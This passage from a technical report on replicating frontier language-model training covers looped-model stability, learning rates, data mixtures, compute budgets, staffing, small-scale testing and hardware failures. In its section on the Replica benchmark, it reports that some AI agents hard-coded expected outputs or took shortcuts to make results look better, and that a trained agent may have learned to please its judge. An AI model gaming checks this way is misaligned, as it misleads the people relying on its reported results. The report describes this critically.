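To test what happens without the constraint, the hobbyist trained three much smaller versions for 300 steps, with eight loops each. One kept the constraint, and the other two had an unrestricted growth factor that started at 0.368 in one and 0.95 in the other. The constrained version produced usable gradients throughout. In both unrestricted versions, the gradient fell to zero within 20 steps and stayed there, and the loss stuck at 6.238. That is the natural logarithm of 512, the number of possible tokens, so it is the loss of a model that assigns every token the same probability. Because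 the loss never jumped, an engineer who watched only for a sudden rise would have missed the failure.

This was one person's small experiment, and the training text consisted of random tokens. Even a perfect model can't get its loss below 6.238 on such text unless the text repeats, so the frozen loss is poor evidence of failure by itself. The vanished gradient is better evidence, since a working network would still get some correction from each batch.

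The explanation also accounts for only one of the two failed versions. In the version that started at 0.95, the growth factor passed 1 almost immediately, as the theory predicts for a failing run. In the other, it never exceeded 0.75 at any step the hobbyist reported, so something else must have made that run fail. The learning rate of 0.05 probably contributed, since it was 50 times the highest rate that Prairie and colleagues tried.

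*Parcae* provides stronger evidence that the constraint matters. Prairie and colleagues trained looped models at five learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The basic design worked only at the lowest rate. Adding extra normalisation of the hidden state, an established remedy, made 4 × 10⁻⁴ workable too. With the constraint, training succeeded at all five rates. In the basic design, the growth factor was 1 or more in the runs that failed and stayed below 1 in those that succeeded. When the researchers turned an ordinary 140-million-parameter transformer into a looped one, it diverged until they added the constraint.

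Prairie and colleagues, however, report exploding hidden states and loss spikes, not the silent loss of gradients seen in the home test. According to both sources, leaving out the constraint can ruin a run, but a replicator can't rely on either to predict what the failure will look like. Prairie and colleagues also caution that they tested only small models.

### Which omissions cost most

No one appears to have tested the full recipe for a frontier-scale model by removing one part at a time. Any ranking of which unpublished details matter most therefore has to rely on small experiments and developers' reports of their own choices. Four kinds of detail stand out: stability fixes, the learning-rate schedule, the order of the training stages and the data mixture.

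A replicator who misses a stability fix can end up with no model at all, and may not notice the omission for a long time. Even with the growth factor under control, Prairie and colleagues saw loss spikes after about 170,000 steps in their larger runs, which they fixed by normalising the input to the loop. A short trial would not have shown that this was necessary. Another of their fixes affects only some uses of the model. They varied the number of loops from one sequence to the next instead of using one number for a whole group. This made almost no difference to the loss when the finished 140-million-parameter model ran eight loops (2.98 against 2.97), but with a single loop it cut the loss from 8.99 to 3.38.

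Learning rates are easier to estimate, but the estimates can be well off. The K2 Team found that the best rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters in use. Applying the values in *K2-Horizon* to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters at a time, gives a peak rate of about 1.0 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but DeepSeek used 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Neither team is necessarily wrong, because DeepSeek used a different optimizer and batches nearly three times as large. Still, in the basic looped design, a factor of two in the learning rate was the difference between a run that trained and one that diverged.

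The shape of the learning-rate schedule matters too. DeepSeek lowers the rate at the end of pre-training. The K2 Team kept its flagship model's rate at the peak until pre-training ended, averaged four checkpoints from the last 4,500 steps, and lowered the rate only in mid-training. Someone who copied only the K2 pre-training settings would miss both the averaging and the reduction, and would probably get a worse model than the same data could have produced.

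The order of training stages can cause problems unrelated to any single setting. When the K2 Team applied its reinforcement learning for mathematics to its smallest model late in mid-training, the model's answers lost their variety. The team solved this by alternating between mathematics and coding. For two of the larger models, training the coding specialist worked better when it started from a version already trained on mathematics than from the general one. These are the team's observations of its own models and may not carry over to others, but they suggest that a recipe is incomplete without the order of its stages.

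The data mixture is the detail that replicators most often find missing, and small experiments can mislead them when they choose their own. The K2 Team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of its three candidate mixtures. The mixture richest in instruction-style text did best, averaging 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, and the one richest in web text did worst, averaging 36.6. The team then used the results of many small runs to predict the scores of a 31-billion-parameter model. The predicted order was the reverse, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. The team chose the web-heavy mixture but never trained the alternatives at full size, and the prediction is for a model about 20 times the size of the largest one used to make it.

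The predicted difference is only about two points, and the team attributes its largest gains to new and more varied text rather than to better proportions. If that holds elsewhere, lacking the original text hurts a replica more than lacking only the exact proportions. Poorer data is also harder to detect during training than instability, because the loss curve can still be smooth. The shortfall may become clear only when the finished model is tested on benchmarks.

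## Budgeting compute, data and people

Once a team has chosen an architecture and a number of training tokens, it can estimate the arithmetic in the main training run with a single multiplication:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D,$$

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing the gradient takes about four more operations, which makes six.

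### From tokens to a rental bill

The flagship model of *K2-Horizon* uses 23.6 billion parameters per token and saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, so

$$C \approx 6 \times 23.6\times10^{9} \times 15.1\times10^{12} \approx 2.14\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about seven times the compute for GPT-3.

The K2 Team trained on NVIDIA's H200 chips. NVIDIA rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that the team used for most of the arithmetic. Real runs are much slower because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of the rated speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. EleutherAI got slightly less than that from its A100 chips. At 40%, the flagship needs

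$$\frac{2.14\times10^{24}}{0.4 \times 9.89\times10^{14}} \approx 5.4\times10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds},$$

or 1.5 million chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in about two months, and a single server with eight chips in about 21 years. At 30% utilisation the total rises to 2 million chip-hours.

Each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds $1.5 million to the bill. The table assumes $2 an hour, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not a quoted price. It applies the same method to the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* and to Grok 4, a closed xAI model whose total compute Epoch AI has estimated.

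| Model | Parameters per token | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H200-hours at 40% | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon flagship | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | $3 million |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 3 million | $6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | $3.5 million |
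| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 million | $14 million |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million |

Grok 4 took about 230 times as much compute as the K2 flagship, if Epoch's estimate is right. At a flat $2 an hour, Grok 4's compute would cost $700 million. That fits the "hundreds of millions" that Bengio and colleagues give for developing a leading system, although real companies don't pay that flat rate.

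The 32B model has less than a tenth of the flagship's parameters but needed twice the compute, because it has no experts and every token passes through the whole network. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the cluster has to hold all 379 billion of the flagship's parameters during training. The K2 Team kept a 32-bit master copy of them, and the AdamW optimizer adds two running averages per parameter. If those also take 32 bits each, the total is 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.5 terabytes. That alone fills 33 H200 chips, so a group with one server couldn't train this model the same way even if it had 21 years.

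### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula ignores the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For the flagship, with 61 layers and an attention operation 6,144 numbers wide, this adds roughly

$$6 \times 61 \times 6{,}144 \times L$$

operations per token, where L is the length of the training sequence in tokens. At the 8,000 tokens used in pre-training, the addition is about 13%. At 512,000 tokens, it is more than eight times the formula's own figure. The K2 Team trained on only 1.9 trillion tokens in mid-training, so the formula alone puts that stage at 13% of pre-training. With attention included, it comes to about 40%. That is an upper estimate, since it assumes that attention always spans the whole sequence, but a budget that treats the long-context stages as a small extra is likely to be wrong.

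Post-training the flagship took another 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. The formula estimates reinforcement learning poorly because the model spends much of that time generating attempts in sandboxes, search engines and simulated conversations.

Small experiments use comparatively little compute. To choose its data mixture, the K2 Team trained 33 small models on each of three candidate mixtures. Even if all 99 runs had been as large as the largest, they would have used about 2.5% of the flagship's pre-training compute. Failed large runs and rollbacks use far more, and nobody can know in advance how much. Cottier estimated total compute for GPT-3 and OPT-175B at three to four times that of the final run. At that ratio, a project with a $3 million final run would spend $9 to 12 million on compute, but two projects from 2020–2022 are a weak basis for a budget today.

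Salaries are an additional cost. Paying thirty people $100,000 each for a year costs as much as the flagship's pre-training at $2 an hour. For a model of this size, staff may well be the larger expense.

The models that replicators are trying to match also keep improving. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investment. They add that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, though larger pre-training runs still help. Pre-training, the easiest cost to estimate, is therefore probably becoming a smaller share of the total.

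### How much of the leaders' advantage is know-how

A compute budget assumes that an outsider gets as much out of each operation as the original developer did. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated its training compute with the same formula of six times parameters times tokens. Then they fitted the equation

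$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta\log_{10} C + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon,$$

where y is the score after correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score. On the right, β measures the benefit of compute, δ is the progress that all developers share in a given period, ν is the developer's own advantage, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

The equation makes it possible to express know-how as an amount of compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so an advantage of ν is worth a factor of

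$$10^{\nu/0.79}.$$

Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 came to 0.69, which means a developer at the start would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one at the end to reach the same score. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

| Factor | Share of the variation among all 809 models | Contribution to the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 (log-odds) |
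|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | about 7% | +0.7 |
| The developer's own know-how | 14% | +0.3 |
| The individual model | 47% | −1.3 |

The right-hand column compares the best model of the first period, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, which scored 84.6%. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, far outweighing the other factors, and that increase alone would have produced the whole gain. GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict.

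Know-how matters much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, from Google's Flan-UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. But part of this drop comes from how compute is counted. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it, and the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models and high-quality data as possible ingredients of the "secret sauce", so a developer's apparent skill may partly reflect compute that it or someone else used earlier.

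The results are weakest for the companies whose models outsiders would most like to copy. The compute figures for many large closed models, including GPT-4.5, are outsiders' guesses. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the guess, the contribution of compute would drop from 2.9 to about 2.1, still most of the 2.5-point gain. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the guessed figures, and compute remained the main factor for the top models. The estimates of developers' own know-how are less certain. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard error is nearly as large as the estimated advantage, so the data cannot rule out that these companies have no advantage over small developers.

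The study also excludes reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering, because its data did not include the compute used for those steps. Most of today's leading models are reasoning models. When the researchers added ten of them, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

For a replicator, the most useful number may be how much compute efficiency varies between models from the same company. Among the major developers, after adjustment for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from specialisation and fine-tuning, but a team that hired experienced staff from a leading company still could not count on matching that company's best result.

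### Finding enough text

Cottier ranked data well below compute as an obstacle to copying GPT-3. But GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the K2 flagship used fifty times as many.

*K2-Horizon* illustrates how much web text a developer discards. The K2 Team ran three automatic quality classifiers over 7.75 billion documents containing 6.75 trillion tokens, and placed each document in one of five tiers according to its best score. The top two tiers, from which the team built its training subsets, held 1.9 trillion tokens, or 28%. The filter was lenient, since a document needed only one good score out of three to qualify.

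The team made up much of the difference with synthetic text. Other language models, mostly OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of its pre-training data. These models solved 250 million mathematics problems, wrote 259 million programming tasks and turned retrieved web pages into lesson plans, legal memoranda and many kinds of arguments.

This turns part of the data problem into a compute problem. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so if Qwen3-32B had written all 10 trillion tokens, the cost would have been

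$$2 \times 32\times10^{9} \times 10^{13} = 6.4\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or 30% of the flagship's pre-training. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture of experts with far fewer parameters in use, so the text it wrote cost much less per token. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the source documents that the models had to read and everything the team threw away. For one collection of 3.2 trillion tokens, the K2 Team kept only the final text and dropped the reasoning that led to it.

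Getting varied text was harder than getting a lot of it. A model that repeatedly receives the same request to invent a programming problem tends to return similar ones. The K2 Team therefore combined each request with a random programming concept, a snippet of real code and settings such as difficulty and field of application. It then compressed the output to check for repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. Text from an early version of one pipeline shrank noticeably more than natural text, while text from the final version shrank about as much.

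The K2 Team gave less weight to correctness, checking few of the mathematics solutions and running none of the generated code. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding it would reduce variety. Skipping these checks would save a replicator a lot of work, but the team does not compare a model trained on checked data with one trained on unchecked data.

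Licences limit which text and teacher models a group can use. The K2 Team releases its models and most of its data under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. It removed text written by Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama models from two groups of NVIDIA datasets, probably because of licence terms. Its main teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, is also under Apache 2.0. A group that ignored licences would have more text to choose from, so licences mainly restrict those who intend to publish or sell the result.

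Groups that can afford to generate text therefore find data a smaller obstacle than it used to be, and those that reuse what the K2 Team has released find it smaller still. Data remains a large obstacle for groups that want the original developer's mixture or that work on a subject with little good text to start from.

### Finding people who can do it

*K2-Horizon* names more than 70 core contributors, far more than the core teams of GPT-3 and OPT-175B had. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the list covers six models as well as evaluation and software for running them. Thirteen people worked on the machine learning and infrastructure for pre-training, and thirty on the data for post-training, though some contributors appear in several groups. A replicator who hires only experts in large training runs would be short of people to work on post-training data, which took more people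 than any other part.

Volunteers can fill some of these roles. More than 1,000 people from 250 organisations contributed to BLOOM. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies. The researchers found that a small, selected group usually does the early work and that participation widens after release, when outsiders can adapt and test the model. How much outsiders can contribute depends on the expertise a task requires, how easily the project can split it into parts and who controls access.

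This makes sense because a wrong setting in the main run can waste weeks on a thousand chips, while a poor translation or faulty test from a volunteer does little harm. But the 17 interviews were with people from projects that produced a model, so they can't show how many projects failed for lack of skill.

Part of the skill is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. A recipe can include an instruction to look at the data, but not the ability to notice what is wrong with it. The K2 Team calls reading random documents one of its most valuable practices. The team expected the mathematics problems with the longest solutions to be the hardest, but most were about whether a large number was prime or what its prime factors were. Such questions made up 4% of all the problems but 59% of the Qwen3 solutions that ran past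 the length limit, and 70% of those from GPT-OSS. Anyone can now copy this lesson because the team wrote it down, but somebody will still have to notice the different problems in the next project.

Nobody has measured how much tacit knowledge contributes by itself. Mertens and colleagues estimate developer advantages, but their estimates combine tacit knowledge with better data, teacher models and software, which are all easier to buy or download than experience.

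### Can AI agents replace the experts?

AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out tasks in many steps, already write much of the code in AI research. If they could also replicate published work, a small group might need fewer experts. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks for training and testing agents to do this. The tasks come from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and on AI for science. In each task, the agent is given a paper with a results figure removed and must reproduce the figure by running the experiment. It has 60 minutes, internet access and one-seventh of an H200 chip. If that is too little for the original experiment, the agent must design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

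Another AI agent inspected the code and the record of the attempt, and gave scores from 0 to 1 for five things: the figure's likeness to the original, support for the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper describes, use of compute, and honesty. A correct-looking figure was therefore not enough for a good score. To check the scores, the researchers collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had doctorates or were working on them.

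Falck and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday directs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, which does most of the programming. Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex alone on 73% of machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the AI-for-science tasks, which the researchers had kept out of training. Its average score on the AI-for-science tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's.

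The gain is modest. Codex could already write the code, and Faraday added direction. According to Falck and colleagues, Faraday more often built the mechanism a paper describes, while the other agents more often wrote the expected output directly into the program or took shortcuts that made their results look better. This suggests that training can supply some of the judgement a human expert would otherwise provide.

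There are reasons to discount the result. The judge was also Codex with GPT-5.5, and its scores served as the reward during training, so Faraday may have learned to score well with this judge in particular. The human experts agreed that Faraday was better, but only on attempts where the judge had already put it ahead. The papers are well known, so the models may have been trained on them.

The larger problem is scale, since one hour on a seventh of a chip is about a ten-millionth of the 1.5 million chip-hours for the K2 flagship. Replica tests whether an agent can fill the gaps in a paper with a small experiment, a skill that is useful for preparing a large run. It doesn't test whether an agent can keep a thousand chips working for two months or decide what to do when the loss jumps.

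Falck and colleagues also cite Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who report that leading agents are good at the engineering in a replication but struggle with many of its scientific aspects.

Agents of this kind would save a replicator much programming. They would help less with errors like the 32 silent ones in *Plumbline*, where the training code runs to the end and somebody has to suspect the result is wrong.

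## Testing at small scale and keeping the hardware running

A bug in the training code or a bad learning rate is cheapest to find before the main run starts, but testing at full size is too expensive, so developers choose most settings on small models and carry them over to the large one. In one of its tests on small models, the K2 Team tried nine learning rates for every configuration. Nine full runs of its flagship would have taken 13.5 million chip-hours, or $27 million at $2 an hour, to prepare for a run that costs $3 million. If the number of training tokens shrinks in proportion to the model, compute falls with the square of the model's size, so nine trials at a hundredth of the size use less than a thousandth of the compute of one full run.

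### Carrying settings up from small models

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. Each number that a layer computes is a weighted sum, with one term for every unit of the layer's width, d. Optimizers such as AdamW move each weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient. When the weights move in a coordinated way, the sum changes in proportion to ηd, so the same rate causes bigger changes in a wider network. To keep the change constant, η has to fall as 1/d. With a fixed number of layers, the number of parameters N grows roughly as d², which gives

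$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{d} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This matches the K2 Team's square-root rule, which came from trials on dense models (models without experts). The peak rates in *K2-Horizon* run from 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the flagship. Following the rule exactly would give the flagship 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The close match doesn't show that the rule holds at full size, because the team used the rule to choose the rates.

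The flagship is a mixture of experts, so the team also checked whether adding experts changes the best learning rate. It trained six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts, two of them active at a time. The best rates ranged from about 3 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻² with no clear trend, and the model with 128 experts had the same best rate as a model without experts. Batch sizes and training lengths also varied between these runs, so the results only weakly support ignoring the number of experts when choosing the rate.

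Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed avoiding the extrapolation with μP, a scheme that builds the network's width into the formulas for the learning rate and the random starting weights. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best base learning rate then stays about the same as the network widens, so a team can tune it on a small model and use it on the large one. This is called hyperparameter transfer. A hyperparameter is any setting that the developer chooses and training doesn't adjust.

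Batch size is harder to settle this way. The K2 Team had planned batches of 67 million tokens for the flagship, close to what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It scaled the target down for three small models with widths of 512, 640 and 768, and compared each scaled-down batch with one about half as large. The smaller batch reduced the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On held-out text, it reduced the loss by only 1.1% at width 512 and 0.4% at width 768, and raised it by 0.1% at width 640, where training loss had improved most. The team still halved the flagship's batch to 34 million tokens. The evidence for that choice is thin, since the flagship is eight times as wide as the widest model tested.

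### Comparing loss curves across sizes

Settings that looked right on small models can still be wrong at full size, and it is hard to tell from the loss, because nobody knows in advance what the loss of a new model should be at a given step. Bergsma and colleagues get an expectation from a smaller model of the same family. They divide the loss by its final value,

$$\ell(s) = \frac{L(sT)}{L(T)},$$

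where T is the total number of steps and s is the share completed. If the settings scale properly, the normalised curves of small and large models nearly coincide, which the researchers call collapse. A run that leaves the shared curve may have a fault.

This helped the researchers with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Its smoothed training loss rose suddenly only after 90% of the run, but comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had started to go wrong at about 60%. The job had restarted around then with a different allocation of computing power, which pointed to the cause. The kernel that computed the loss (a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) made numerical errors only when the chips processed the batch in portions of certain sizes. After the researchers fixed it and resumed training from before the problem began, the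 run followed the expected curve.

The final loss is unknown while a run is under way, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by aligning its loss curve with the small model's between 25% and 50% of training. This makes the check of little use early on. It also gives false alarms, because some of their larger models left the shared curve late in training when the loss on the training text fell unusually fast, even though the loss on held-out text stayed on course.

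For the curves to coincide, Bergsma and colleagues found, the models need the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same AdamW timescale. The timescale comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a factor of ηλ per step, where λ is the decay setting, so that the effect of an old update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. As a share of the whole run this is

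$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}.$$

For the K2 Team's 32B model it comes to about 111,000 steps, or 10% of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models don't meet these conditions, and their curves don't coincide, but the models work.

Four of the K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 to 32 billion parameters in use, have nearly identical normalised curves. They don't strictly meet the conditions either, because all four trained on 22 trillion tokens, so their tokens per parameter ranged from about 680 to 5,800. The match suggests that the settings scaled consistently and that the conditions may be looser than Bergsma and colleagues describe. But the team normalised the curves by their final values, so the comparison doesn't show how well the check would have caught a fault during the run.

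Qiu and colleagues had reported the effect earlier in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), using small tasks such as predicting chess moves. In their experiments, the curves revealed wrongly scaled settings even in small models whose final losses were nearly identical. A replicator could therefore use the check during small trial runs, when a mistake wastes little compute.

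Predictable curves also reduce the compute needed for trials. Bergsma and colleagues tested several weight-decay settings on models with 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters, and used the expected shape of the curve to predict each final loss. After 30% of training for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, they could pick a setting almost as good as the best. For the smaller model, picking the run with the lowest loss at that point did not work.

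### What small tests miss

For its earlier 70-billion-parameter model, *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team tested learning-rate schedules on a model with 257 million parameters. Lowering the rate to zero gave a loss of 2.815, slightly better than the 2.845 from stopping at 10% of the peak. In the full run, the loss and the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak. The team suspects that the updates had become too small for the number format, and it kept the rate at 1% from then on. The small model's rate had started twelve times higher and spent only a short time at such low values.

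Training instability can be just as hard to predict. Researchers can deliberately reproduce some kinds in small models, but even a full-length run of a smaller model may be a poor guide to how a larger one will behave. The K2 Team trained its 7B and 32B models on the same text in the same order, and had to roll back the smaller one 43 times and the larger one 13 times. The 3.7B model, with almost the same recipe, needed one rollback.

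Other problems depend on the number of chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of about 60 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, that trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. At that scale, the engineers encountered a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. They found it by combining monitoring data from the five organisations involved. Training throughput also fell by 22% when they went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to change how they split the model across the chips to recover it.

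### Splitting a model across chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and one chip would take centuries to train it. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

| Method | What each chip gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch and a full copy of the model | The chips must combine their gradients at every step |
| Sharded data parallelism | Part of the batch and a share of the parameters | The chips must fetch each layer from one another before using it |
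| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the matrices in each layer | Heavy traffic inside every layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens must travel to their experts and back |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Chips stand idle while they wait for others |
| Context parallelism | A section of a long text | Attention needs data from the other sections |

To train the K2-Horizon flagship, the team used tensor and expert parallelism among the eight chips in each server, where the connections are fastest, and sharded data parallelism between servers. It added context parallelism only in mid-training, when the texts became long.

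It left out pipeline parallelism because of the idle time. In a simple pipeline with p stages, where the chips process the batch in m portions, each chip is idle for a share of

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

of the time. With four stages and three portions, that is half. In *K2-V2*, each group of eight chips had only three sequences to process per step, too few to keep a pipeline busy.

The hardware can also force changes to the recipe. The team's scaling formula gave a batch size of 1,136 sequences for K2-V2, but the team used 1,200 to suit the number of chips. A replicator with a different cluster may be unable to copy a published batch size and would then have to adjust other settings.

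A mistake in the split may not stop the program. If a chip receives the wrong slice of a matrix but the slice has the right dimensions, the computation still runs. Training may then partly compensate for the mistake, because the optimizer lowers the loss even of a faulty network. The model would be somewhat worse, but its loss curve would look normal to anyone without a reference curve to compare it with. The faulty kernel in the 1.8-billion-parameter run went unnoticed for a similar reason.

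### How often hardware fails

In most large runs, all the chips work in step, so one failed chip stops the whole job. Meta spent 56% of OPT-175B's training time dealing with failures, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips and lost less than 10% of the training time, even though the run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) credits automated recovery with limiting the lost time and reports that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions.

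*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips. The table compares that job's interruption rate with Llama 3's and with the failures Lablup recorded for Solar Open. The figures for the Meta job are based on an assumed eight chips per server.

| Training job | Chips | Recorded events | Average gap | Events per 1,000 chips per day |
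|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 0.47 |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.6 hours | 0.29 |
| Solar Open | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 3.2 days | 0.61 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Lablup also counted server slowdowns, but they are close enough for planning. A replicator training a model like the K2 flagship on a thousand chips for two months should expect about 20 to 40 interruptions.

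At much larger scale, restarting the whole job stops being practical. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves

$$\frac{18-10}{18} \approx 44\%$$

of the time for training. Their remedy is to divide the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. This reduces the stall to three minutes and raises the useful share to 80%. They conclude that the method doesn't noticeably harm the model, but they tested this on 256 chips and extrapolated, so the conclusion has the usual weakness of small tests.

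### Restarts, slow servers and silent errors

Most replicators will have far fewer chips and can rely on restarting from a checkpoint, but the share of failures that a plain restart fixes varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and another on 256 chips in which it fixed 73%. A team therefore needs spare servers as well as restart software. The Solar Open cluster had three spares for 60 working servers.

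Lablup's system retried failed jobs automatically, usually after about 11 minutes. Four of the 12 series of retries (33%) got training running again, compared with 12.5% of manual recovery attempts. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. At those rates, 40 interruptions in a 1,500-hour run would cause roughly 76 hours of downtime with automatic retries and 132 hours without. The sample is small, and the engineers may have handled harder cases by hand.

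The K2 Team also treats automatic restarts as routine. Its software relaunches a failed job from the latest valid checkpoint, and a separate monitor watches the loss. The flagship model restarted 30 times in 57,000 steps of mid-training.

A slow server is harder to detect than a dead one because it may not report an error. It also holds up every other server, since they all have to wait for it. Lablup's operators recognised slow servers only by comparing the speeds of different training sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was taken out of use. Lablup also cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, in which 59% of large jobs had slow components and finished about 35% late on average.

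The most troublesome faults are silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from such errors in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one error every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures cover only errors that somebody noticed or could estimate.

In the 32,000-chip job, numerical faults of this kind caused 37 interruptions, about 5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all of them to seven servers, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. To find bad servers, the researchers ran a short training job on each one, with identical data and fully repeatable arithmetic, and looked for servers whose checkpoints differed from the others. A small group could run the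 same test before it starts training, though it would have to turn off some of the fastest attention code during the test.

### Moving to other chips

Most of the software for these tasks targets NVIDIA's chips, and even a new generation of those chips can cause problems. For example, early B200 software failed to compile parts of the Solar Open team's model. A group that uses another maker's chips has to replace or adapt many of the kernels.

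Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, adapted DeepSeek's smaller V4 model to AMD's MI250. He only ran the finished model, which is easier than training it. An early version generated about 60 tokens per second, but its calculations were wrong. One kernel returned only zeros. After Huang replaced it, the first stage of the expert calculation matched a direct calculation almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.999996, where 1 means exact agreement in direction. The second stage scored about 0.24 because the fast kernel required the weights in a different order, with blocks of 16 rows arranged 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. Reordering the weights once, when the model loaded, fixed the problem. The first corrected version generated only about 15 tokens per second, and reaching 89 took much more work and twice as many processors.

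Later, Huang found that all the processors were reading certain attention values meant for the first one. Until then, he could not trust a comparison with the old kernel, because a correct new kernel would have given a different answer. Simple test data could also hide errors. If every scaling factor has the same value, putting them in the wrong order does not change the result.

Huang checked the whole model mainly by asking it a fixed question about the capital of France, for which he knew the exact tokens to expect. He warns that passing this check doesn't guarantee correct results on long texts or with other batch sizes. In his final speed tests, the first token of the answer changed from one round to the next for two of sixteen requests of about 16,000 tokens each. Someone training a new model on unfamiliar chips has even less to check against, because there is no finished model yet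 to compare its answers with.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows that large-scale training on other chips is possible. The team further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to make it better at planning and optimisation problems. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

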